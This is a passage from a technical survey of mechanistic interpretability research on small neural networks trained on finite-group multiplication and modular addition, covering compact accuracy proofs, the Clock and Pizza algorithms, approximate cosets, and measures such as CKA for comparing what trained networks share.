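Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than correlations and ablations, so they used compact proofs. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee a level of accuracy without running it on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, since a good explanation should lead to a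 high guaranteed accuracy and a short proof.

For the ρ-set account, a computer program receives the trained weights and a label for each neuron that gives its irrep and its vectors. It then takes four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network whose neurons follow the ρ-set formulas exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin. One input pair is enough, because the margin is the same for all of them.
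3. For each input pair, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

The resulting share of pairs is a lower bound on accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation makes the idealised network a poor match for the real one, which lowers the bound.

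Running every input takes a number of operations proportional to m·|G|³, where m is the number of neurons and |G| is the size of the group, while the proof takes a number proportional to m·|G|². On S₅, running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and the proof took 0.75 seconds. These times exclude the search for the labels, which the researchers ran several times for each network, keeping those that gave the best bound.

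Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with 128 neurons each on S₅, all on the same training set. They report that the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The average bound was 50.4%, but about half the networks had a bound close to 100% and most of the others had a bound of 0%. The true average accuracy was 100%.

A similar program for the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. The coset account specifies where a neuron's tables are constant but not which values they take, so the program had to use the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified. The output bias, which Stander and colleagues' description omits, made the problem worse. Wu and colleagues therefore trained more networks without a bias, but the bound was still 0%.

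All 100 networks had neurons that were constant on cosets and used a single irrep, but these zeros show that the two properties, as stated, are too weak to guarantee that a network multiplies correctly. This does not refute the coset account, as Wu and colleagues say. The bound depends on how the informal explanation is translated into a program, and a less pessimistic translation might have produced a better one.

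The successful proofs guarantee that the right answer has the highest logit, but attempts to bound the loss, which also depends on the network's confidence, produced no useful bounds.

### Networks that do not complete the circuit

Wu and colleagues found by inspection that the ρ-set account fails in 45 of the 100 networks. The bound averaged 91.7% across the other 55, which accounts for the whole 50.4% average across all 100, so the 45 contributed practically nothing to it.

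Some networks do not have a common vector a. The neurons for one irrep then measure height along different directions, the two substitutions in the formula no longer work, and the margin can vary between input pairs. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, so training had probably reached a poor solution. Even so, their directions all lay in a single plane. Wu and colleagues suggest that training normally produces a common direction because this makes the margin uniform, a property that Morwani and colleagues had proved for networks with the largest possible margin.

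In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron. The researchers suspect that the existing neurons approximate the complete sum, much as the neurons in modular addition approximate an integral over phases. If so, these networks use a working method that the proof cannot capture.

Because all the networks shared one training set, the difference between complete and incomplete circuits apparently came from the starting weights. The seed therefore affects both which irreps a network learns and whether it learns a complete circuit for them.

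The account failed for 48 of 100 networks trained on S₄ and 78 of 100 trained on A₅. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. The A₅ networks had 256 neurons, but extra width did not noticeably help.

For some groups, a complete circuit needs more neurons than the trained networks have. On D₅₉, the smallest ρ-set of a two-dimensional irrep has 59 vectors, so a complete circuit would need 3,481 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues' networks without attention had 128 and still learned the task. In every group they examined, Wu and colleagues found neurons that each use one irrep and have an output matrix that matches the product of the input matrices. The complete sum over pairs is a special case for groups with small ρ-sets.

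### Interventions that succeed where the coset account cannot hold

Stander and colleagues had argued for the coset circuit by altering trained networks and checking that accuracy changed as expected. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks have no cosets to track.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.071 |
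| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of either embedding | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 0 | 76.9% | 0.83 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Every change that helped or harmed the S₅ networks had the same kind of effect here. Noise with mean 1 was again more damaging. Taking the absolute value helps because it roughly doubles the useful half of each ReLU's output, which makes an already correct network more confident.

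The interventions could have refuted the coset account if they had gone differently, but their success is only weak support for it.

### Two groups with the same characters

A newcomer to interpretability tried another way to separate the two earlier accounts, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 as *How a network learns a finite group*. The author's project page, *Mechanistic interpretability*, describes the design, which is to train the same model on two groups with identical character tables but different subgroups. The groups are the dihedral group of 104 elements (the symmetries of a regular 52-sided polygon) and the dicyclic group of the same size. Each has four irreps of dimension 1 and 25 of dimension 2. All of the dihedral group's irreps are real, while 13 of the dicyclic group's are quaternionic. The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of two elements, and the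 dicyclic group has one.

The two groups differed most clearly in how easily the networks learned them. Of 138 seeds for each group, 129 generalised on the dihedral group and 112 on the dicyclic group, after a median of 18,500 and 37,700 passes through the data respectively. The nine dihedral failures all reached at least 88% accuracy, whereas 17 of the 26 dicyclic failures never got beyond memorisation. In networks without attention, every dicyclic run eventually generalised, but took almost three times as long as the dihedral runs. The gap nearly disappeared in a transformer four times as wide, so the quaternionic irreps may simply need more width, though this comparison used only four seeds per group.

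The structure of single neurons suggests why, since a neuron for a quaternionic irrep needs more coordinated weights. In preliminary work, Wu and colleagues wrote every irrep with real numbers and found coefficient matrices of rank one for real irreps, two for complex ones and four for quaternionic ones. The rank-one theorem cannot extend to quaternionic irreps, because a table of real numbers always has a coefficient matrix of even rank for these irreps.

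To look for cosets, the author trained simple classifiers to predict from the transformer's activity which coset of a subgroup the product belongs to. These classifiers were often perfect, but in both groups, classifiers given only the few irreps the network used did at least as well on average across the 105 seeds that generalised on both. The author concluded that cosets add nothing beyond the irreps.

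This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Stander and colleagues had proved that a coset circuit also concentrates its weights on a few irreps, so their account does not predict any extra signal. If each neuron is a projected ρ-set, the information about cosets and the information about irreps are the same. The classifiers also covered only the seven proper normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The coset circuits on S₅ mostly use subgroups that are not normal, such as H₁. Their natural counterparts in the dihedral group are the 52 subgroups that consist of the identity and one reflection, which the classifiers did not cover. The result therefore does not contradict McCracken and colleagues' finding of cosets in dihedral networks.

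The dicyclic group provides a stronger argument, which the post does not make. For 12 of its 13 quaternionic irreps, no element except the identity fixes any nonzero vector. A neuron that uses only one of these irreps therefore cannot be constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than the identity. Networks that rely on such irreps must do something other than track exact cosets.

Another measurement shows how much the number of seeds can matter. The author calculated how much better full representation matrices explain the logits than characters do. An earlier version of the work used 27 seeds and found average gains of 0.074 for the dihedral group and 0.055 for the dicyclic group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.25), and the author described the result as a real null rather than a lack of data. With 105 seeds, the gains were 0.063 and 0.038, and the difference was significant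 (p = 0.0019). The difference had grown only from 0.019 to 0.025, so the first comparison had too few seeds to detect it. The difference was also in the opposite direction to the author's prediction, and the post doesn't explain why.

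## Whether modular addition networks share one algorithm

Every modular addition network described so far gives the right answer the highest score by adding up cosines of ω(a + b − c). Networks could compute these cosines in different ways, so two runs with the same frequencies could still use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two ways of doing this, Clock and Pizza, along with some networks they could not explain. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have since argued that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single method.

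### Clock and Pizza

Both methods first place each number on a circle. Zhong and colleagues use the name Clock for Fourier multiplication, which adds the two angles and gives candidate c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)). An attention layer can help with the multiplication because its attention weights depend on the inputs.

Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points instead, which only requires addition. The midpoint is

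cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and these lines cut the disc into slices. For frequency 1 modulo 7, these are the pairs whose answer is 2:

| Pair | Position of the midpoint along the line | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
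| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

To get from the line to an answer, the network uses absolute values, which two ReLUs can produce together. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is close to |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b)), because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Candidate c then gets the score

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)),

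which is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The squaring neurons analysed earlier produce the same factor, squared.

Pizza is unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 6, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a network with constant attention, its accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b. The network's other frequencies normally compensate for these failures. For each main frequency k, the embedding also had a circle with frequency 2k. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle for k share a point on the circle for 2k, so the second circle works best where the first one fails. By the end of training, however, the network was 99.7% accurate without these extra circles, so it hardly needed them.

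Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. Distance irrelevance divides the variation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b by its variation over all pairs. It is near 0 if a − b determines the logit, as in Pizza, and near 1 if a − b makes no difference. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In Pizza only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. These are the values for their two main networks:

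| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.17 | 0.994 |
| Learned attention | 0.85 | 0.334 |

When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the first network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The gradient measure is weaker evidence for this network because constant attention treats the two embeddings almost alike, and the gradients would therefore probably be nearly symmetric whatever method the network learned.

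### Attention strength and width

To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention, using an attention rate that runs from 0 (constant) to 1 (fully learned). At a width of 128, networks learned Pizza at low rates and Clock at high rates, with a clear transition between them. Wider networks switched at a higher rate. They attribute this to extra width strengthening the linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number.

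The attention rate does not completely determine which method a network learns. With fully learned attention and a width of 1,024, one network found after several tries had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by both measures. Other networks fell between the Clock and Pizza methods, perhaps because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas. One network with learned attention had a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

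The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the transformers with two to four layers, passed a test for circular embeddings. A network passes only if the four largest principal components of its embedding (the directions in which the embedding varies most) are nearly pure waves. Some of the embeddings that failed looked like lines or looping curves.

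McCracken and colleagues later attributed the looping curves to plotting two principal components with different frequencies, and illustrated this with a network modulo 91. Two components with the same frequency give a circle. This explains the shape of the plots, but not why the networks failed the test. The test checks each component separately, so two pure waves with different frequencies would pass. However, principal components can mix two circles of similar strength, so a network that uses circles may still fail the test.

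### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues looked for what Clock, Pizza and networks without attention have in common. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which states that a number's remainders modulo several factors determine the number modulo their product, if no two factors share a divisor greater than 1. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

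The team expected networks with a composite modulus to work this way. The networks did learn frequencies that match a factor of the modulus, but often only one, alongside others that match no factor. The neurons for both kinds of frequency looked alike. The team therefore loosened the definition of a coset.

Frequency 11 shows how. Modulo 66 it repeats every six numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 share a point on the circle and form an exact coset. Modulo 67 no two numbers share a point, but these numbers stay close together. Neighbours on the circle differ by a step size, which is the multiplier from the relabelling described earlier. Here it is 61, because 11 × 61 is one more than a multiple of 67. Each step of 61, which is the same as going back by 6, covers 1/67 of a turn. A cosine that peaks at 0 therefore falls off slowly:

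| Numbers | 0 | 6 and 61 | 12 and 55 | 18 and 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.961 |

The cosine stays positive for 16 steps in each direction. These 33 numbers are an approximate coset, the paper's term for any unbroken run of such steps.

In the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, each frequency gives higher scores to a run of candidates around the right answer, and only the right answer is in the middle of every run. This is another way of describing the sum of cosine scores. The full template requires the number of frequencies to grow with the logarithm of the modulus, as in the bound described earlier, and requires neurons whose phases select different runs. It does not specify how the network combines a and b, so it covers both Clock and Pizza.

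The evidence comes mainly from fitting cosines to neurons. A "simple neuron" adds a cosine of input a to a cosine of input b, both with the same frequency, then applies the ReLU. This form fitted nearly all first-layer neurons well in every architecture. The fit improved as the layer widened from 512 neurons to about 16,000, because weak secondary frequencies faded.

The team then replaced the neurons with their fitted waves and measured accuracy, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. In networks without attention, with up to four hidden layers, accuracy stayed at 100% for a large share of the combinations. In transformers, the replacement worked only for the first layer. Many neurons in deeper layers also contained a wave in a + b, a second-order term that a sum of separate waves in a and b cannot produce. When the team included these terms in the fitted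 waves, the transformers were again accurate in a large share of settings.

### Discs and doughnuts

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes that input pairs form inside four network architectures trained on addition modulo 59. Two had no attention; one added the embeddings of a and b, and the other concatenated them. The other two were Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention.

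Their theorem concerns the phases of simple neurons. If every neuron of a given frequency has the same phase for a as for b, its input depends only on the midpoint, so the 59² pairs form a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons preserve both angles and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock that had already added the angles would produce a circle at this stage.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance for the frequency they looked at, and the input pairs formed a disc. In a network that concatenated its embeddings, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, and the input pairs formed a torus.

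They then trained 703 networks with each architecture and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. If a neuron's phases are equal, this pair has a = b. To compare architectures, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero if the two are identical:

| Architectures compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 |
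| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 |
| Concatenated embeddings and learned attention | 0.172 |
| Concatenated embeddings and constant attention | 0.199 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 0.024 for the first row.) All the differences are statistically significant, but the two transformers are clearly the most similar pair.

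The topological tools compute Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a shape. These are 1, 0, 0 for a disc, 1, 1, 0 for a circle and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. Across 100 seeds for each kind of network, the first layer mostly had discs in both transformers and in the networks that added embeddings, and tori in those that concatenated them. Later layers and the logits had circles or discs. Whenever the researchers checked a disc in the logits by hand, they found a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect.

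Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop paper by largely the same team, makes a less sweeping claim. It describes Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both transformers, followed by Clock-like terms in later layers and in the logits.

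The more cautious version fits the evidence better. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in their Clock network, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. A network that used only the disc would fail for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so this network must have another source of information. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point to a possible source. With learned attention, which they describe as a weak non-linearity, a few first-layer neurons also contain a wave in a + b. The transformers also have a skip connection that carries the attention layer's output past the hidden neurons, and the comparison of neuron inputs does not cover this path.

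They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, using all 59³ combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. The ranges for constant and learned attention overlapped, so neither measure always separates the two. Even so, the discrepancy in average gradient symmetricity was 0.77. They label this an extremely strong difference in their table, but in the text they describe the distance between the two transformers as small.

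### What the phases explain

The disagreement becomes easier to follow if one writes the input of a simple neuron as a product:

cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂) = 2 cos((ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos((ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2).

The neuron does not respond to pairs for which the first cosine is zero. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, all the neurons fail to respond to the same pairs, and the logits contain the Pizza factor. If the differences φ₁ − φ₂ are spread evenly around the circle, different neurons fail to respond at different values of a − b. The factor then averages to a constant, 2/π, and the logits are those of a Clock.

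A ReLU network can produce Clock logits without attention. In Zhong and colleagues' side experiments, networks that concatenated embeddings before one hidden layer had very high distance irrelevance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and learning rule in networks without attention that received concatenated one-hot inputs. The paper concludes that none of these networks uses Pizza. That is right for the logits, but a high value does not show that a network multiplied the inputs through attention, as the original Clock account supposed.

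The same paper shows why a good fit alone cannot show which method a network uses. Clock cosines explain 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza logits, and the Pizza formula explains 81% in artificial Clock logits. Adding Pizza terms to a Clock fit is a better test. It raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza logits, but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks.

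Changing one input at a time also distinguishes Clock from Pizza. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reports that networks trained on group multiplication become equivariant in both inputs. For addition, this means that raising a by 1 shifts every logit to the next candidate answer without changing its size. Clock logits have this property, but Pizza logits do not, because their size depends on a − b, which changes when only a is raised. McCracken and colleagues checked for approximate equivariance by raising both inputs by 2. That leaves a − b unchanged, so Clock and Pizza would both pass.

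Whether networks share one algorithm depends on the level of description. Clock and Pizza networks can have the same kind of neuron and differ only in how the phases are arranged, but this arrangement affects which sums come out wrong when only one frequency is used. In Chughtai and colleagues' terms, this is weak universality.

### What would count against the shared template

Parts of the template are too broad for any experiment to contradict. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. Their statement about deeper layers, that neurons there activate on linear combinations of approximate cosets, is even weaker. For a prime modulus, subtracting a run of three numbers from a run of four can leave a single number, so linear combinations of runs can produce any table.

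Three claims remain that could prove false: first-layer neurons are close to single waves, the network uses few frequencies, and the scores from different frequencies add up. A network that placed the numbers on a line, added them and subtracted n when the total reached n would violate all three. None of the studies described here found such a network, although Zhong and colleagues left their line-like embeddings unexplained.

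The second-order terms in deeper transformers do not contradict any of the three, because they appear after the first layer. But they show that a transformer's layers do different things from those of a network without attention. The few first-layer neurons with such terms are exceptions to the simple form.

Half-integer frequencies directly contradict the first claim. McCracken and colleagues found neurons with these frequencies, which they call fine-tuning neurons, in about a quarter of their runs. In one network modulo 91, a group of four such neurons contained the frequencies 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, from strongest to weakest. A wave that completes six and a half cycles around a circle of 13 points would produce the same order. Such a wave does not join up with itself after a full turn, so describing it takes a mixture of whole-number frequencies. Deleting all four neurons barely changed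 the accuracy, so this is a minor exception. McCracken and colleagues also point out that such neurons still activate on approximate cosets, but the definition is so broad that this is weak evidence.

A larger exception is that one-hot networks with a single hidden layer learn nearly all the frequencies, while the template requires roughly log n. The paper limits its logarithmic claim to networks with a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer, but Schiffman's long-trained transformers belong to that group and still approached the full set.

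The nearly square waves in Swaroop's networks fit the template better than they fit the cosine model. A square wave has one value on a run of neighbouring numbers and another everywhere else, so it marks an approximate coset exactly. Swaroop proves that ReLU networks built from square waves, with random phases for a and b, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows, so the method does not require the smooth shape of a cosine.

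### A conjecture about all groups

McCracken and colleagues extend their claim to every finite group. They conjecture that the universal structures in networks trained on group multiplication will be coset circuits or, more generally, approximate coset circuits (Conjecture 4.9). The conjecture builds on the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found in networks trained on S₅ and S₆. It does not define approximate cosets for non-cyclic groups, but McCracken and colleagues suggest measuring distance on a Cayley graph, which links each element g to gs for some chosen element s.

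The same team has tested the idea on two more families of groups. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports that transformers and networks without attention learn the same divide-and-conquer algorithm on dihedral groups. The number of representations they need grows logarithmically, and each representation corresponds to a Cayley graph. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied groups such as the pairs of remainders modulo a prime p and found a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

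The second family is an easy case for the conjecture. With two or more remainders, every frequency is constant on the cosets of some subgroup, so any neuron with a single frequency tracks exact cosets. The dicyclic group would be a harder test, because most of its quaternionic irreps rule out exact cosets, as described earlier. A neuron that uses one of these irreps might still count as tracking an approximate coset, depending on a definition that the conjecture leaves open.

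## How to measure what two trained networks share

Two networks can use the same method for modular addition and still score exactly zero on the general similarity measures that researchers use when they have no list of possible features.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a score called linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is now in wide use. To calculate it, one gives both networks the same inputs and records their activity in two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron or embedding coordinate. After subtracting each column's average,

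CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if X turns into Y by rotation, reflection and rescaling. It is 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

Suppose that one network modulo 7 embeds the numbers on the circle for frequency 1, and another on the circle for frequency 2. X then has the columns cos(2πt/7) and sin(2πt/7), and Y has cos(4πt/7) and sin(4πt/7). All four columns already have an average of zero. The first entry of YᵀX is the sum of the products of the two cosines:

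| Number t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Cosine, frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Product | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.20 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0 |

The other three entries are also zero, so the CKA is 0.

We can now relabel the second network by giving each number t the weights that belonged to 4t. Its first column becomes cos(4π · 4t/7) = cos(16πt/7), which equals cos(2πt/7) because the two angles differ by t full turns. The sine changes in the same way. Y is now identical to X, so the CKA rises from 0 to 1, even though the relabelled network uses the same method and adds exactly as well as before.

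If each embedding has several equally strong frequencies, the CKA is the number of shared frequencies divided by √(m₁m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of frequencies in the two networks. By this formula, seven of the ten pairs among the five runs of Nanda and colleagues would score 0, and the other three would score between 0.22 and 0.25. Relabelling a whole network cannot always raise the score to 1, because many sets of frequencies are not relabelled copies of each other. But some relabelling always matches at least one frequency, so searching for the best relabelling would give any two sets of four frequencies a score of at least 0.25.

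Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relabel each frequency's neurons separately, which makes the groups of neurons comparable but discards information about which frequencies occur together.

CKA works better on images than on one-hot inputs. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match corresponding layers of image classifiers trained from different starting weights, which earlier scores had failed to do. A likely reason is that images already resemble each other to different degrees, which gives every network a similar starting point, whereas one-hot inputs are all equally far apart.

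Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for combinations of X's columns that correlate with combinations of Y's. It also gives 0 for two pure circles with different frequencies. But its score stays the same when either representation is transformed by an invertible linear map, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that such scores cannot distinguish between representations that have as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. The networks of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues embed 59 numbers in 128 dimensions. CCA would rate two such embeddings as identical if they kept even faint traces of all 29 frequencies.

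In hidden layers, the CKA between networks with different frequencies is only approximately zero, because ReLUs add weak waves at multiples of each neuron's frequency, and some of these match waves in the other network. For a large modulus, two wide hidden layers with frequencies k and 2k have a CKA of about 0.03 if their neurons' phases are evenly spread and each neuron has the same phase for a and b. The CKA is far lower for most other pairs of frequencies.

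Real hidden layers contain such extra waves too. In the C₁₁₃ networks of Chughtai and colleagues, the waves in a, b and a + b at the key frequencies left 8% to 10% of the variance in the neurons' activity unexplained. Waves in a − b and waves at multiples of the key frequencies probably account for much of it.

### When equal outputs imply equal representations

Identifiability theorems state when two networks must have the same representations up to a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers networks whose logit for answer y on input x is a dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) lists the M activations of the last layer before the logits and g(y) lists the output weights for y. If two such networks give every answer the same probability on every input, then an invertible matrix turns one network's f into the other's.

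The proof compares pairs of answers. If both networks assign the same probabilities, the ratio for any pair is also the same, so (g(y) − g(y′))·f(x) has the same value in both networks. M suitable pairs give M linear equations, which determine one network's f(x) from the other's.

The M differences between output weights must be linearly independent, which requires at least M + 1 possible answers. A network with 512 hidden neurons and 113 answers does not meet this condition. The condition is not the main obstacle, though, because *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result without it.

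The main obstacle is that networks with different frequencies assign different probabilities to the same answers. In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequencies 1 and 2 give the same best answer but rank the wrong answers differently, so the theorem does not apply.

The disagreement affects the probabilities less as the weights grow. The table shows the effect of multiplying both networks' cosine scores by the same factor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one network's probabilities are from the other's, and is zero if they are equal.

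| Factor | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence | CKA of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.018 | 0 |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 0.00002 | 0 |

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that, in general, the KL divergence between two networks can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map comes close to turning one representation into the other. Their construction permutes the answers' output weights, moves the representations to match, and then lengthens the output weights. The example modulo 7 is an instance of this construction, since going from frequency 1 to frequency 2 permutes the answers around the circle. In their simulation, increasing the length of the output weights from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while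 the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

They also looked for the effect in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one training run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). Retraining can therefore permute the clusters, but these two networks did not have nearly equal outputs, since the KL divergence between them was above 1.1.

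Comparing two networks' logits is a more reliable way to tell whether they share representations than comparing their probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that networks with close logits must have similar representations up to a linear map. A small KL divergence between the networks' outputs also limits the distance between their logits if no probability is close to zero, but they found this bound too loose to be useful. In modular addition, training pushes the probability of every wrong answer towards zero, which loosens the bound further.

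All these theorems concern the last layer before the logits. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers, which include the embeddings, as an open problem.

### Same function or same interpretation

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks using only their weights. The method requires networks that multiply linear functions of the input together instead of applying ReLUs. Such a network computes a polynomial, and the score, called tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two networks' polynomials. Networks with different weights can score 1, but only if their polynomials are the same up to a positive factor.

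Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that scores based on activity can miss behaviour that the test inputs do not trigger. This is less of a concern in modular addition, where a researcher can test every pair of inputs. Tensor similarity also does not solve the problem of different frequencies, because two networks that add with different frequencies compute different functions and so should score close to 0. They applied tensor similarity to modular addition only within one training run, where it separated the initial, memorising and final stages.

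In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is. This question is closer to weak universality. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal description of a network that reproduces its outputs within a set error, and an implementation as any setting of the weights that the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

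The formal definition allows for approximate equivalence. Two interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent if the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations is below ε. This is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer with a procedure called Congruity:

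1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of the first as to a variant of the second. Score 1 if it is and 0 if not. The distance is the error that remains after fitting one network's activity to the other's with a linear map.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and add the two scores.
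4. Repeat, average the totals to get s, and return 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each check gives 1 about half the time, so s and the congruity are both about 1. If every variant is closer to its own set, s is 2 and the congruity is 0. A weakness of the formula is that s is also 1 when one check always gives 1 and the other always gives 0, which could happen if one network's variants were tightly clustered and the other's were scattered widely around them.

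To calibrate the procedure, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count its elements. Sun and Toneva converted each program into 100 transformers that differed in architecture and weights. Transformers from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs, but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

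They then tested language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. In a third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next word. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and symbols, and significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence.

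None of these experiments involved modular addition. If one measured congruity on that task in the obvious way, by changing unimportant neurons, every variant would keep its original network's frequencies. No linear map turns a circle for one frequency into a circle for another, so two networks with no frequencies in common would have a congruity near 0, even though both use Fourier multiplication.

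Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which the procedure compares interpretations depends on which changes are made in the first step. To test whether two networks share a method of addition, the variants would have to include relabelled networks. Each network's variants would then cover many frequencies, and the congruity of two single-frequency networks should rise towards 1. But whoever makes those variants must already know that relabelling preserves the method, and knowing this is part of the interpretation that the procedure was meant to avoid.

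### Faults in experiments with seeds

Logit similarity and coset concentration compare each network with a known list of features, so researchers don't have to match the two networks to each other. Conclusions about the effect of the seed still depend on how researchers chose the runs and counted the features.

Many experiments change the starting weights and the training split together, often through a single seed. Varying just one is better, but the result may hold only for the fixed choice of the other. Training every combination of, for example, ten sets of starting weights and ten splits (100 runs) would be more informative, because it would show whether runs with the same starting weights share more frequencies than runs with the same split.

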